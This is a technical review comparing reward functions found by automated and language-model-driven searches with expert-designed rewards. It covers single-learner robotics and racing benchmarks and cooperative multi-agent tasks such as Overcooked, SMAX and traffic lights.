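The effort in the table is the effort a team needs to learn from one finished reward function. It excludes the computation and human work that went into finding that function, so a reward function that takes little effort to learn from can still have taken a great deal to find. Unlike the effort objective here, the team experiments by Liu and colleagues counted the time spent learning a reward towards the agents' time limit for each decision.

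The published numbers allow a rough estimate of how many later training runs would make up for the effort of the search, though Grunitzki and colleagues do not calculate this. Each later run with the searched reward takes 37.97 − 26.83 = 11.14 fewer units of effort than a run with the baseline. Assume that each of the 1,000 evaluations in a search takes one training run. If an average run during the search takes as much effort as a run with the final searched reward, the search takes 26,830 units, and the savings match this after about 2,400 later runs. If it takes as much effort as a run with the baseline, about 3,400 later runs are needed.

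Several things could change this estimate:

- Bad candidates probably cost more than the baseline, because agents that rarely deliver the object use up more steps in each episode.
- If each evaluation averages five seeds, the search takes about 12,000 to 17,000 later runs to repay.
- If all 30 repetitions were necessary to find this reward function, the number is about 72,000 to 102,000.
- If the search runs in a simulator and later training happens on physical robots, where a step might cost a thousand times as much, three or four later runs are enough. This only works if a reward function found in the simulator also suits the robots.

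Hardly anyone needs to train the same two agents on the same small grid thousands of times. A search like this is worthwhile if people can reuse its result for many new teams or layouts, or if the final behaviour is valuable enough by itself. The estimate leaves out the second benefit. A single team that makes millions of deliveries saves more than five steps on each, which could justify the search without any further training.

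Human labour is the hardest of these kinds of effort to compare, because the experiment didn't measure it. People chose three numbers for the baseline, while for the search they wrote ten features and two objectives, set up the optimiser, and picked one result out of 102. On this task the search may well have taken more human work than designing the reward it replaced.

The comparison could look different when a task keeps changing. Rana, Oesterle and Brinkmann (2024), in *GOV-REK*, argue that designing rewards for a multi-agent system usually takes a massive effort specific to one problem, and that this effort is wasted when the system's dynamics change drastically. An expert then has to start tuning again. With a search, the old weights may be just as useless, but the feature list and the objectives may still apply, and the new tuning takes computing time instead of working hours. If the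 changed task contains situations that aren't on the list, people have to add them.

An expert who designs a reward function by trial and error also uses computation. Trying 20 versions and training five teams on each would take 100 training runs, a tenth of what one search used here. A fair comparison would count the training runs and working hours for both hand design and automatic search.

### Other ways to combine speed and quality

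A Pareto front lets the designer postpone the decision about how much speed is worth. Most other methods settle it before the search begins, sometimes without making it obvious. Take two invented reward functions for a task like the one above. With "Slow", agents need 100 steps per episode for the first 50 episodes and 12 steps from then on. With "Quick", they need 100 steps for only 10 episodes, but never get below 15. The winner depends on the measure:

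| Measure | Slow | Quick | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps per episode once learning is over | 12 | 15 | Slow |
| Total steps in 1,000 episodes | 16,400 | 15,850 | Quick |
| Total steps in 2,000 episodes | 28,400 | 30,850 | Slow |
| Steps per episode after a budget of 40 episodes | 100 | 15 | Quick |
| Episodes before the agents get below 20 steps | 50 | 10 | Quick |

Total steps are the area under the learning curve. Fitness over a whole lifetime, which Singh and colleagues used in the original optimal reward problem, also adds up performance during learning. Grunitzki and colleagues write that the standard problem doesn't consider the trade-off between fitness and effort, which is right if fitness scores only the final behaviour. A lifetime score does include learning speed, but the length of the lifetime fixes how much speed counts relative to final performance. Here, Quick scores better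 in lifetimes of up to 1,183 episodes and Slow scores better in longer ones, so a designer who picks 1,000 episodes favours Quick, even if they chose that length for an unrelated reason.

A weighted sum makes the exchange rate explicit. *From Intents to Actions* (2026) uses the standard form, which multiplies each objective by a weight and adds the results. If the weights sum to 1, they can be read as probabilities, and the sum is then the expected score when chance decides which objective counts. For the earlier candidates A and B, the designer could minimise

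steps + c × effort

where c is the number of steps per episode that one unit of effort is worth. A has a score of 12 + 40c and B has 14 + 25c, so A wins if c is below about 0.13, and B wins above that. The right value of c depends on the units, and few designers could name it before seeing the candidates.

A weighted sum can also miss good compromises. For example, an invented candidate D with 13.5 steps and an effort of 33 would be on the Pareto front, because none of the other candidates dominates it. But D has a lower sum than A only if c is above 0.21, and a lower sum than B only if c is below 0.06. No value of c satisfies both conditions, so a search that minimises this sum would never choose D, even if the designer considers it the best compromise. A two-objective search could keep D, but it has to spread its evaluations across the whole front, while a weighted sum can concentrate them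 on one part.

*Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* also describes lexicographic ordering, which ranks objectives by importance and improves each one only as far as possible without worsening the more important ones. If fitness ranks above effort, A wins regardless of its effort. Measured scores are almost never exactly equal, so effort would hardly ever affect the choice unless the designer treated small differences in fitness as ties.

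A fixed training budget limits the effort that learning can take. In *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design*, Urgun and Gungor (2026) search for reward functions for cooperative teams, and give every candidate the same amount of computation to train agents from scratch. This makes the total computation predictable, and reward functions score poorly if agents learn from them too slowly. But a reward function that needs only a tenth of the budget scores no higher than a slower one that catches up by the end. The size of the budget can also change which reward function wins, since Quick wins with 40 episodes and Slow with 60.

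Buşoniu and colleagues argue that a realistic goal for agents that learn together should cover performance during learning as well as the eventual result. Such a goal could, for example, limit the time agents take to reach a desired level of performance, or set a minimum level for every moment of learning. The minimum matters most when agents learn on real machines, because a robot can damage itself or its load in a few early episodes even if the total learning effort is low.

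## Have searched rewards matched expert ones for a single learner?

Most of the hand-designed baselines so far were simple, but robotics and racing specialists have written far more elaborate reward functions. The searches that compete with these use language models to write candidate rewards as code.

### Eureka

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *EUREKA*, let the language model GPT-4 write rewards for simulated robots. For each task, the search goes through these steps:

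1. A script collects the parts of the simulator's source code that define the robot's state and actions, leaving out any existing reward. GPT-4 receives this code and a description of the task.
2. GPT-4 independently writes 16 reward functions. Each returns the total reward and a list of its components, such as a reward for closeness to the goal and a penalty for spinning too fast.
3. A reinforcement-learning algorithm trains an agent on each candidate whose code runs, and a fitness measure scores the agent.
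4. The program writes a "reward reflection" on the best candidate. This is a text that lists the value of every component, and the fitness, at several points during training.
5. GPT-4 receives the best candidate and its reflection, and writes 16 new versions. It can change a constant, change the formula of a component, or add a component.

After five iterations, the search returns the best candidate from any iteration. Ma and colleagues ran the search five times for each task, so each task had up to 400 candidates.

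Writing 16 candidates at once protects against faulty code, because the probability that none of them runs falls exponentially as the number of candidates grows. In every environment, at least one of the first 16 ran. The reflection indicates which part of a reward to change. For example, a component that stays constant throughout training gives the agent nothing to learn from, and a fitness score alone wouldn't reveal this. Removing the component values and leaving only the fitness scores lowered the average result on one group of tasks by 28.6%.

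Eureka was tested on 29 tasks with ten kinds of robot. Nine tasks came with the simulator Isaac Gym, and the other 20 came from Bi-DexHands, a benchmark of tasks for two robot hands, such as passing an object or turning a cup. The human baselines were the benchmarks' own reward functions, written by the reinforcement-learning researchers who designed the tasks. All agents learned with PPO, using settings tuned to make the human rewards work well, which favoured the baseline.

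Because the tasks measure fitness on different scales, the researchers used a normalised score for the Isaac Gym tasks:

(fitness with the searched reward − F₀) / |fitness with the human reward − F₀|

Here F₀ is the fitness of an agent that learns from the fitness measure itself. A score of 0 means the searched reward is no better than using fitness as the reward, and 1 means it is as good as the human reward.

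Ma and colleagues report that Eureka matched or beat the human rewards on all nine Isaac Gym tasks and 15 of the 20 two-handed ones, which is 24 of 29, or 83%. The human reward was better on the other five. The best-known version of this result is that Eureka outperformed the human rewards on 83% of the tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52%, but the 83% appears to include ties.

GPT-4's first attempts were on average worse than the human rewards, and only later iterations of the search did better. Writing 32 first attempts also gave worse results than two iterations of 16, so feedback helped more than extra sampling did. Most of the searched rewards correlated only weakly with the human ones, and a few that correlated negatively still produced much better agents.

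On several two-handed tasks, the researchers also started the search from the human reward. The resulting reward beat both the human reward and the one Eureka found from scratch, even where the human reward was poor. They suggest that designers generally know which variables matter but are less skilled at combining them into a reward. The same was true of the thirst penalty in the hungry-thirsty task.

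### Three searches from 2026

Eureka has since become a baseline for newer methods. One of its weaknesses is that each iteration builds only on the best candidate from the previous iteration, even if all 16 of those candidates are worse than an earlier one.

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RF-Agent*, keep every candidate in a tree, in which each new reward function is a child of the one it modifies. The search walks down from the root, and at each branching point it chooses the child with the highest value of

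Q + λ ( √(2 log(N_parent + 1) / N_child) + v )

Q is a normalised score that reflects the fitness of the candidate and its descendants. N counts visits, so the square root favours children that the search has rarely tried. The last term, v, comes from the language model's estimate of how likely the reward is to produce an expert-level agent, which helps when all early candidates score close to zero. The factor λ shrinks over time, which shifts the search from exploring to improving what already works. At the end of the path, the language model writes new candidates by changing the structure, changing the weights, reusing components from high-scoring candidates, reasoning over the sequence of changes that led there, or deliberately trying something different.

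*R²E* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead keeps a pool of the five best rewards found so far and gives the language model three sets of instructions. As an "Explorer" it must write rewards that differ from the best ones, as a "Guardian" it makes small stabilising changes to the best one, and as an "Evolver" it combines two rewards. The second iteration has 12 Explorer, two Guardian and two Evolver candidates, and the last has eight Guardian and eight Evolver candidates.

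In *EvoNav*, Zhao, Hua and colleagues (2026) try to reduce the training needed to find a reward function for steering a robot through a crowd of up to 20 simulated people. The first stage trains no agents and checks whether each candidate reward ranks recorded trajectories sensibly, with success above progress and progress above collisions. The second stage trains small policies for 8,000 steps each, and the third trains full policies for ten million steps.

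| | RF-Agent | R²E | EvoNav |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 17 (7 from Isaac Gym, 10 from Bi-DexHands) | 14 (6 from Isaac Gym, 8 from Bi-DexHands) | Crowd navigation in two settings |
| Human baseline | Rewards supplied with the benchmarks | Rewards supplied with the benchmarks | Reward of CrowdNav++, an existing navigation method |
| Main margin | Normalised score of 2.68 against 1 on Isaac Gym | Normalised score of 2.49 against 1 on Isaac Gym | 93.2% successful trips against 89.4%, and 95.6% against 94.0% |
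| Training runs per search | 80 for Isaac Gym, 512 for Bi-DexHands | 80 | 128 short and 24 full |
| Seeds for the final reward | 5 | 5 | Not stated |

For RF-Agent and R²E, the five seeds are repeated training runs with the finished reward. The spread between them therefore doesn't include variation from the search, which might find a better or worse reward if run again.

All three groups also reran Eureka, and its results varied widely. In Gao and colleagues' tests, Eureka's average normalised score was 0.63 with GPT-4o-mini, a small language model, well below the human rewards. With the larger GPT-4o, it was 2.00. Chang and colleagues measured 1.46 with Qwen3-Max. In crowd navigation, Eureka scored below the human reward in both settings, with 86.7% against 89.4% in one and 92.7% against 94.0% in the other.

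Most of the margin by which the averages exceed 1 comes from one task. The next table gives normalised scores for each task, calculated from the published results. The first two columns of scores use the tests by Gao and colleagues with GPT-4o, and the last two use those by Chang and colleagues.

| Task | Eureka | RF-Agent | Eureka | R²E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anymal (walking) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
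| Quadcopter (flying) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Ant (running) | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Humanoid (running) | 0.8 | 1.2 | – | – |
| ShadowHand (turning an object) | 1.4 | 1.6 | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| AllegroHand (turning an object) | 2.0 | 2.1 | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| FrankaCabinet (opening a cabinet) | 6.9 | 10.7 | 3.1 | 8.1 |
| Average | 2.0 | 2.7 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Average without FrankaCabinet | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 1.4 |

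The human reward hardly worked on FrankaCabinet. In tests by Gao and colleagues, it scored 0.11, compared with 0.04 when fitness was used as the reward. The normalised score divides by this small difference, so any reward that leads to a working policy gets a very high normalised score. If this task is excluded, the newer searches still beat the human rewards by about a third on average, and Eureka beats them by 10 to 20%.

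The language models' training data may explain some of the gains over human rewards. GPT-4's training data ended in September 2021, around or before the release of both benchmarks, so it probably contained little about them. Later models may well have been trained on the benchmarks' human rewards, and perhaps also on the rewards that Eureka's developers promised to publish. A search with such a model could start from an expert's solution even if no one provided it.

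EvoNav's first candidates are variations on a simplified version of the expert-designed CrowdNav++ reward. With the searched reward, fewer trips ended in collisions (4.5% instead of 7.9%), but the robot spent more of its time in places where people were about to walk. This intrusion measure rose from 4.18 to 7.71 in the setting where people behave unpredictably, and from 3.06 to 8.89 in the other. A designer who cares about pedestrians' comfort might therefore prefer the hand-designed reward.

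The baseline's score also varies. Zhao and colleagues report a success rate of 89.4% for CrowdNav++ in their main results and 84.3% in a comparison of five language models. All five models beat the 84.3%, but two of them, at 86.2% and 88.5%, fall short of the 89.4%.

Most of EvoNav's improvement came from the stages that need little computation. Its 128 short training runs take about one million steps in total, while the 24 full runs take 240 million. The full runs raised the success rate only from 92.9% to 93.2%, a difference within the reported spread. They also reduced collisions from 5.9% to 4.5%, but more trips ran out of time.

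### When nobody can write the fitness measure

These searches need a fitness measure that a program can compute. Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues (2024) object in *REvolve* that a person who could write a good fitness measure for driving could probably write a good reward as well, so they use human preferences instead. Evaluators watch two clips of 30 to 40 seconds, each of a different trained agent, and choose the one they prefer. An Elo system, like the one that rated the capture-the-flag players, turns these choices into fitness scores. The evaluators also tick boxes to mark what was good and what needs improvement, and GPT-4 receives this feedback when it modifies a reward or combines two.

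Hazra and colleagues tested REvolve on simulated driving, a running humanoid and a robot hand opening a door, and report that its agents did better than Eureka's. The 2026 studies ran a version of REvolve that took its feedback from the simulator instead of people, so its scores don't measure the value of human preferences. This version scored about the same as Eureka in the tests by Gao and colleagues and higher in those by Chang and colleagues (1.85 against 1.46).

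Human evaluation takes more time with every added candidate. A study of the racing game Gran Turismo 7 uses a model that can interpret video to do most of the evaluation. Its baseline, the reward function for GT Sophy, is the most carefully developed in this section. GT Sophy is a racing agent that has beaten top human players, and reinforcement-learning experts and game designers refined its reward over time. The function rewards progress along the track and overtaking. It penalises leaving the track, hitting walls, touching other cars, causing a collision, and two kinds of jerky steering. The penalty for causing a collision grows with the square of the difference in velocity.

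Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, asked whether a search could match this reward from a one-sentence goal, to "win races while obeying standard motorsport racing rules and maintaining good sportsmanship". (The lead authors of this study and the Eureka article are different people named Ma.) One learner races against 19 opponents that the game controls, so this is a single-learner problem despite the other cars. Each iteration works like this:

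1. GPT-4o receives the goal and a list of the available variables, and writes ten reward functions. Each is a weighted sum of several components, and the model chooses the weights too.
2. A filter compares the ten with preferences from earlier iterations. If a past comparison preferred one drive to another, a good reward function should give the preferred drive the higher average reward. The filter scores each candidate from −1 (disagrees with every preference) to 1 (agrees with all of them) and keeps the best five.
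3. The system trains an agent on each of the five for 300 epochs, a fifth of the length of a full training run.
4. A second model, GPT-4.1, compares all ten pairs of agents, using video and driving data. A statistical model turns its choices into a ranking.
5. One of the researchers watches the best agent and writes comments. GPT-4o receives these with the agent's reward function and training record, and writes the next ten candidates.

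After four iterations, the researchers trained new agents with the last winning reward for the full 1,500 epochs. They repeated the whole search with ten seeds and compared it with two variants. One variant writes and trains a single candidate per iteration. In the other, a language model writes the feedback instead of a person.

The agent starts last in every four-lap evaluation race. An agent that spends too long touching other cars or off the track counts as finishing last. To set these limits, the researchers trained five GT Sophy agents and used the worst value among them for each kind of offence. GT Sophy therefore passes by definition, which gives it an advantage.

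| | Full method | One candidate per iteration | No human feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searches whose final agent stayed within the limits | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Searches whose final agent placed better than GT Sophy | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Average distance from the best agent to the leading car | 243 m | 269 m | 320 m |

GT Sophy's average distance was 318 m, and that of a human player who regularly ranks in the top 5% was 549 m. The 243 m came from the best of ten searches, so a single search would usually do worse. Seven of the ten full searches didn't place better than GT Sophy, although all ten obeyed the rules about as well as it did. A single search would therefore have had roughly a 30% chance of improving on the expert reward.

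The search replaced the work of writing formulas and choosing weights, but it still relied on human expertise, including to judge the result. Without a person's comments, most final agents broke the limits, so the researcher who watched the drives contributed knowledge about acceptable racing. That researcher belonged to a team that includes developers of GT Sophy. The search also used GT Sophy's training settings, and people had carefully named and commented the variables that GPT-4o received.

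GPT-4.1 was a fairly good judge, agreeing with human experts on 74% of pairs, while the experts agreed with each other on 79%. The filter probably contributed little. Ma and colleagues found that it needs around 100 preferences to predict clearly better than chance, and a four-iteration search collects only 40. The advantage over the single-candidate version therefore probably comes from training five agents and choosing among them.

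The language model found the right reward terms easily but had more trouble setting their weights. All 200 trained reward functions contained some form of reward for progress and penalties for collisions and for leaving the track, and 91% also penalised jerky driving. Changing only the weights could make nearly all the rewards, including poor ones, correlate almost perfectly with one of the best. But the right terms with nearly right weights were not always enough. When the researchers retrained agents on two poor rewards adjusted in this way, one improved, while the other led to better placings but more collisions.

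The search also takes a lot of computing time. Training 20 candidates for 300 epochs takes as many epochs as four full training runs, and one full run of GT Sophy takes about ten days on one graphics processor and a dozen PlayStation 4 consoles. At that rate, one search would occupy the equipment for about 40 days before the final training starts.

### Does the margin shrink as the expert reward gets stronger?

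Searched rewards improve most on human-designed rewards that work badly, and often only match those that work well. Older searches, or ones that use less compute, can do worse than a good human-designed reward.

The clearest evidence comes from the RF-Agent study, in which Gao and colleagues divided ten of the two-handed tasks into two groups by the success rate of the human reward. Where that rate was low, all the language-model searches did well, and RF-Agent was clearly ahead on most tasks. Where it was high, RF-Agent only matched or slightly exceeded the human reward, even with 512 candidates per task. Eureka and REvolve, with the same number of candidates, didn't reach half the human success rate on three of these tasks (placing a grasped object, opening a bottle and stacking blocks).

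The other results fit this pattern. In crowd navigation, EvoNav raised the success rate by 3.9 percentage points in the setting where 10.7% of trips failed under the human reward, and by 1.6 points in the setting where 6.0% failed. It reduced failures by 36% in the first setting and 26% in the second, so its proportional gain was also smaller where the human reward did better. A minority of searches beat GT Sophy's reward, which experts had refined the most.

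Some of this shrinkage would happen even if the experts' skill made no difference. A success rate can't exceed 100%, which leaves little room above a good baseline. Grouping tasks by the human reward's score also exaggerates the contrast. If the human reward had unlucky training runs on a task, that task is more likely to end up in the "hard" group, and the same bad luck makes the search look better there. But neither effect explains why Eureka fell so far below the human reward on tasks where that reward did well. These losses suggest that a strong expert reward is harder to match. Baselines also vary in strength for reasons other than skill, since a benchmark's default reward may not be the best its author could write. A later section examines this problem.

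The size of the search also matters. In tests by Chang and colleagues on the Ant task, the human reward scored 6.33. R²E, with 16 candidates per iteration, scored 4.83 after one iteration, 5.76 after three, 7.26 after five and 7.68 after seven, so it was still below the human reward after 48 training runs but above it after 80. On AllegroHand, where the human reward was weaker, R²E was ahead after the first 16 candidates, scoring 16.6 against 11.4. A search may therefore still beat a stronger expert reward, but it can need more training runs to do so.

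## Have searched rewards matched expert ones for cooperating teams?

For cooperating teams, most studies compare searched rewards with the reward function that comes with a benchmark, such as the cooking game Overcooked or the battle game SMAX.

In Overcooked, two cooks share a small kitchen. They put ingredients into a pot, fetch a dish, fill it with the cooked soup and deliver it. Each delivery earns the team 20 points. The kitchen's layout determines how the cooks have to cooperate. In Forced Coordination, a counter separates them, so they have to pass things across it. In Coordination Ring, they share a circular corridor, and in Counter Circuit, they walk around a central counter.

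SMAX simulates battles from the video game StarCraft. Learning agents control the units on one side, and fixed rules control the enemy. Each agent's unit sees only what is nearby. The team receives a reward of 1 if it destroys all enemies and at least one of its own units survives, so its average reward is its win rate.

Both of these task rewards are sparse, so the benchmarks also include shaping rewards. In Overcooked, a cook earns 3 points for putting an ingredient into a pot, 3 for picking up a dish when the team needs one, and 5 for picking up a cooked soup. In SMAX, the team earns a reward for reducing the enemies' health. People wrote these shaping rewards, but as defaults for everyone who uses the benchmarks.

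### GARDEN

Urgun (2026), in *GARDEN*, searched for one reward function that works across a family of related scenarios. The method has six steps:

1. The learning algorithm trains teams with the built-in reward on three development scenarios and keeps the records.
2. A language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, investigates these records. It can read the code of the environment, the learner and the built-in reward, look at recorded episodes and trained networks, and write its own analysis programs. It can also request up to two full training runs to try out a draft reward.
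3. The model submits a reward program, which gives each agent a number after every step and can remember earlier events in the episode. Two independent sessions each produce one program, and neither has access to the other's work.
4. The learner trains new teams with each program on all three development scenarios. The results become available to the next two sessions. After three such generations there are six programs.
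5. A fixed rule selects one program.
6. Urgun freezes this program and trains new teams with it, from scratch, on two held-out scenarios.

The rule in step 5 gives each program the average, over the development scenarios, of

(result with the program − result with built-in shaping) / max(|result with built-in shaping|, 1)

The score is calculated only from the task reward. It is the relative gain for kitchens and the absolute gain for battles, and the language model does not influence which one is used. If a kitchen's return rises from 200 to 260, the score is 60/200 = 0.3. If a battle's win rate rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the gain is divided by 1, so the score is also 0.3.

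The learner is MAPPO, a version of PPO for teams. Each agent acts on its own observation, but during training a second network estimates future reward from all agents' information, which helps with credit assignment. The learner uses the same settings and trains for the same number of steps, about five million, with every reward. Testing six programs on three scenarios takes 18 training runs, and the drafts take up to 12 more, for a total of at most 30, compared with 80 in a Eureka search.

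In one case from the development phase, the language model wrote an analysis of eight recorded episodes in a kitchen called Bottleneck and found that the cooks never used the second pot. It then drafted a reward that depended on which ingredients the pots still needed and split part of the credit for production between the cooks. Teams trained with this draft used both pots, and average deliveries rose from nine to twelve.

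The other case was a battle of five marines against six. A team trained with the first draft of the reward won 22 of 256 test episodes. After reviewing the fights and missed chances to shoot, the model removed a penalty that each unit received for its own losses and revised several other terms. A team trained with the new draft won 238 of 256, though neither draft became the final reward. The penalty may have taught each unit to stay out of the fight, but so many terms changed at once that the cause of the improvement is uncertain.

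For the battles, Urgun also ran two simpler searches with the same number of candidates and trial runs. One gave the language model standard reports on training, which the table calls "fixed diagnostics". The other was inspired by Eureka and refined the best reward of the previous generation using feedback on its components. These are the results on the held-out scenarios, with standard errors over ten training seeds:

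| Training reward | Forced Coordination (built-in = 100) | Counter Circuit (built-in = 100) | Ten marines against eleven (% won) | Ten random units a side (% won) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in shaping | 100 ± 3.4 | 100 ± 4.3 | 27.3 ± 1.0 | 74.6 ± 1.8 |
| Eureka-inspired | – | – | 87.6 ± 0.9 | 70.8 ± 0.9 |
| Fixed diagnostics | – | – | 91.2 ± 0.7 | 77.1 ± 0.9 |
| GARDEN | 158.2 ± 6.8 | 152.5 ± 15.8 | 96.1 ± 0.9 | 83.6 ± 0.9 |

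GARDEN's rewards beat the built-in shaping in all four scenarios, by 58.2% and 52.5% in the kitchens and by 68.8 and 9.0 percentage points in the battles. One program worked in both kitchens and another in both battles.

In the battle against eleven marines, every searched reward beat the built-in shaping by a wide margin. The weakest search gained 60 points and GARDEN gained 69, so most of the gain came from replacing the built-in shaping, not from GARDEN's wider access to evidence. A reward for damaging enemies may suit an outnumbered team poorly, because the team also has to keep its own units alive. The built-in shaping worked much better in the battle between random units, where the Eureka-inspired reward scored below it and GARDEN scored only slightly above it. Searches for single learners also gained the most where the human reward was weak.

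In Counter Circuit, results with the searched reward varied widely between runs. The standard error of 15.8 over ten runs means a standard deviation of about 50, compared with 14 for the built-in shaping. Some of the ten teams may therefore have gained little or nothing.

### How far GARDEN's results can be trusted

Urgun ran only one search per condition, so the ten training seeds don't capture variation between searches. That variation mattered in the Gran Turismo study, where only three of ten searches led to better placings than the expert reward. Luck in a single search could explain the gap between GARDEN and the search with fixed diagnostics, which is 4.9 points in one battle and 6.5 in the other. Luck is a much less likely explanation for the gain of 60 to 69 points over the built-in shaping against eleven marines, because three separate searches all found rewards that good.

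GARDEN also used much more language-model computation than the two simpler searches. It made 155 calls to the model, with 15.0 million input tokens, while the simpler searches made 18 calls each, with 3.5 and 3.3 million. Urgun acknowledges that the comparison does not separate the effects of better evidence, a different use of earlier designs, and more reasoning.

Pilot runs had included one of the two held-out battles, so what Urgun learned from them may have influenced the study's set-up, even though the search had no access to that battle. The language model's training data may also have included some of the scenarios, since Overcooked and the StarCraft benchmark that SMAX is based on have been public since 2019.

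The kitchen baseline also differed from the benchmark's usual one. In the reference settings, the built-in shaping fades during training, so deliveries make up a growing share of the reward. Urgun kept the shaping constant to match the generated reward. For a three-ingredient soup, it can add as many as 17 points (3 × 3 + 3 + 5), nearly as much as the 20 for delivering the soup. A team trained with constant shaping may therefore deliver fewer soups than one whose shaping fades. The gains of 58.2% and 52.5% are relative to the constant version, and the gain over the fading version is unknown.

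### The same kitchens without shaping

In an earlier study, Urgun and Gungor ran a separate search for each of four Overcooked kitchens. A language model wrote four reward programs, MAPPO trained a team with each for 21 iterations, and the model then used the results to write four more. An automatic check rejected programs with faulty or unbounded outputs, and the search chose the final program by task reward alone.

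Besides the scores, the language model received three measures of how the cooks worked together:

- Payoff imbalance compares the total shaping reward of the two cooks, S₁ and S₂. It is |S₁ − S₂| / (|S₁| + |S₂|), so totals of 30 and 10 give 0.5, and equal totals give 0.
- Incentive alignment is the correlation between the two cooks' shaping rewards from step to step. A negative value means that one cook tends to earn more when the other earns less.
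- Action coupling measures how much one cook's action reveals about the other's, on a scale from 0 to 1.

The baseline was the task reward without any shaping. Average deliveries per episode were:

| Kitchen | Task reward only | Best of first four | Best of next four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 7.40 | 9.00 | 9.40 |
| Forced Coordination | 1.60 | 2.75 | 5.15 |
| Coordination Ring | 0.15 | 5.10 | 7.65 |
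| Asymmetric Advantages | 11.55 | 16.10 | 19.05 |

The gains were largest where the cooks most needed to coordinate and had hardly learned to deliver anything. In Coordination Ring, deliveries rose from 0.15 to 7.65, a 51-fold increase. Urgun and Gungor call it nearly 12-fold, a figure that comes from the returns they report, 13 and 153. The 13 looks like an error, because 0.15 deliveries at 20 points each would give a return of 3.

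In Forced Coordination, payoff imbalance fell from one generation to the next. This fits the task, because neither cook can finish a soup alone and a reward that mostly guides one of them leaves the other without direction. Action coupling rose in all four kitchens. But Urgun and Gungor did not run a search without these measures, so it is unclear whether the measures helped the language model write better rewards.

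The reported spread covers test episodes, not repeated training runs, so it can't show whether another seed would give the same ranking. The baseline, the task reward alone, is also weaker than GARDEN's. The searched reward more than tripled deliveries over that baseline in Forced Coordination, while GARDEN's gain over the built-in shaping in the kitchen of the same name was 58%. These numbers aren't directly comparable, because the two studies used different episode lengths and training budgets, and GARDEN's program was tested in a kitchen that wasn't used to design it. Still, any sensible shaping, including the benchmark's existing points for ingredients and dishes, would probably provide some of the gain that a search achieves over a sparse reward.

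### Traffic lights

In *Beyond Scripted Search*, Li, Tan and Wang (2026) tested their method, ARBO, on a task where useful feedback arrives at every step. ARBO gives a language model access to the complete record of a search. They had found that earlier searches waste much of their computation. In one tree search on seven two-handed robot tasks, 77% of 684 trained candidates neither improved on the best reward nor appeared in any later prompt.

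ARBO stores the code, score, training curves and error messages of every candidate reward. The language model searches these records with ordinary file tools, writes notes on what probably went wrong, and then writes the next candidates. It can't change the scores or start training runs. A simple schedule determines whether it refines the best reward or tries a different approach.

One of the four test areas has several learners. Each traffic light in a simulated road network is a separate agent that learns with its own reward, and the aim is to reduce average vehicle delay. The lights can't communicate, so any incentive to help a neighbouring junction has to come from the reward. Three of the four networks tested have seven, eight and sixteen junctions, and the fourth has only one, so it is a single-learner task.

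ARBO and five other language-model searches each tested 128 reward functions per network. They ended at nearly the same level, with ARBO at 0.95 times the average of the others. Removing parts of ARBO reduced its gain by only 6% on average. In a power-grid task with one learner and very sparse feedback, ARBO scored 2.9 times the average of the other searches, and removing parts of it reduced its gain by 58%. Li and colleagues conclude that careful analysis of past candidates matters most when feedback is sparse. The traffic results also suggest that having many learners isn't enough to make a more elaborate search worthwhile.

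The study changed only the reward and kept the learner's settings fixed, so it isolates the reward's effect well. But it provides little evidence about how searched rewards compare with expert ones. Its traffic charts show the environment's own reward as a reference, and its robot-hand experiments compare the searched rewards with a bare success signal and other search methods, not with the human-written rewards that come with those tasks.

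### Changing the reward during training

The remaining studies change more than the reward function. In *LLM-ALSO*, Wu, Zheng and Xiong (2026) revise a team's reward while the team learns. Their task is Level-Based Foraging, in which agents collect food on a grid and must cooperate to collect some of it.

The shaping reward is a difference in potential, as in potential-based shaping. The potential is a weighted sum of six components, such as exploring the map, approaching food, and having enough agents in place to collect it. One language model diagnoses what the team is doing badly, and another chooses the weights and the overall strength. Some components depend on what happened earlier in the episode, so Wu and colleagues don't claim the usual guarantee that shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged.

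The search first trains teams with six reward functions for 850,000 steps each and continues from one of those teams. At each of two later checkpoints, it copies the partly trained team. One copy keeps the current reward and up to six others get new ones. After a short period of training, the search compares the copies using a fixed rule. In one run, the copy with the current reward scored 0.216 at the first checkpoint and the best copy with a new reward scored 0.383, so training continued from the latter. At the second checkpoint, the scores were 0.765 and 0.767, and the search kept the current reward because the difference was too small.

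The two hand-designed baselines were the task reward alone and a fixed shaping reward that the researchers chose from three preset versions. Another baseline used a single language model to choose a reward that then stayed fixed. The table gives the average return over all of training, where 1 is the maximum, for two of the harder settings. QMIX is a learning algorithm that estimates a value for each agent and combines these into a team value.

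| Reward | QMIX, two agents, 10-by-10 grid | MAPPO, three agents, 15-by-15 grid |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 0.23 | 0.42 |
| Fixed hand-designed shaping | 0.20 | 0.55 |
| Chosen by one language model, then fixed | 0.25 | 0.58 |
| LLM-ALSO | 0.32 | 0.72 |

LLM-ALSO had the highest average in nine of ten combinations of task and learner, though some leads were only 0.01. The hand-designed shaping did no better than the task reward in several of these, so it was a weak baseline for some learners.

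Wu and colleagues kept the learner's settings equal and attribute the differences in results to the reward. But when a changed copy wins, the search keeps its trained policy as well as its reward. Copies with identical rewards would also differ by chance, so choosing the best of several would improve the results even if the new rewards were no better. The baselines were not selected this way during training. In the shorter set-up, the copies can add 14 × 300,000 = 4.2 million steps, twice the length of the run reported in the table. A fairer control would train the same number of copies with the old reward and keep the best one.

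### Lessons for robot teams

*CRAFT*, by Choi, Ryu and colleagues (2025), changes the training even more. A language model splits a task into at most five subtasks and writes a reward function for each. For two robot arms lifting a pot, the subtasks might be to approach the handles, grasp them and lift. After each stage of training, a model that can interpret images uses snapshots and position data to check whether the robots succeeded. If they failed, it uses the training curves to suggest changes to the reward, up to three times. CRAFT then starts the next subtask from the trained policy, but resets the policy's exploration setting and the network that estimates future reward.

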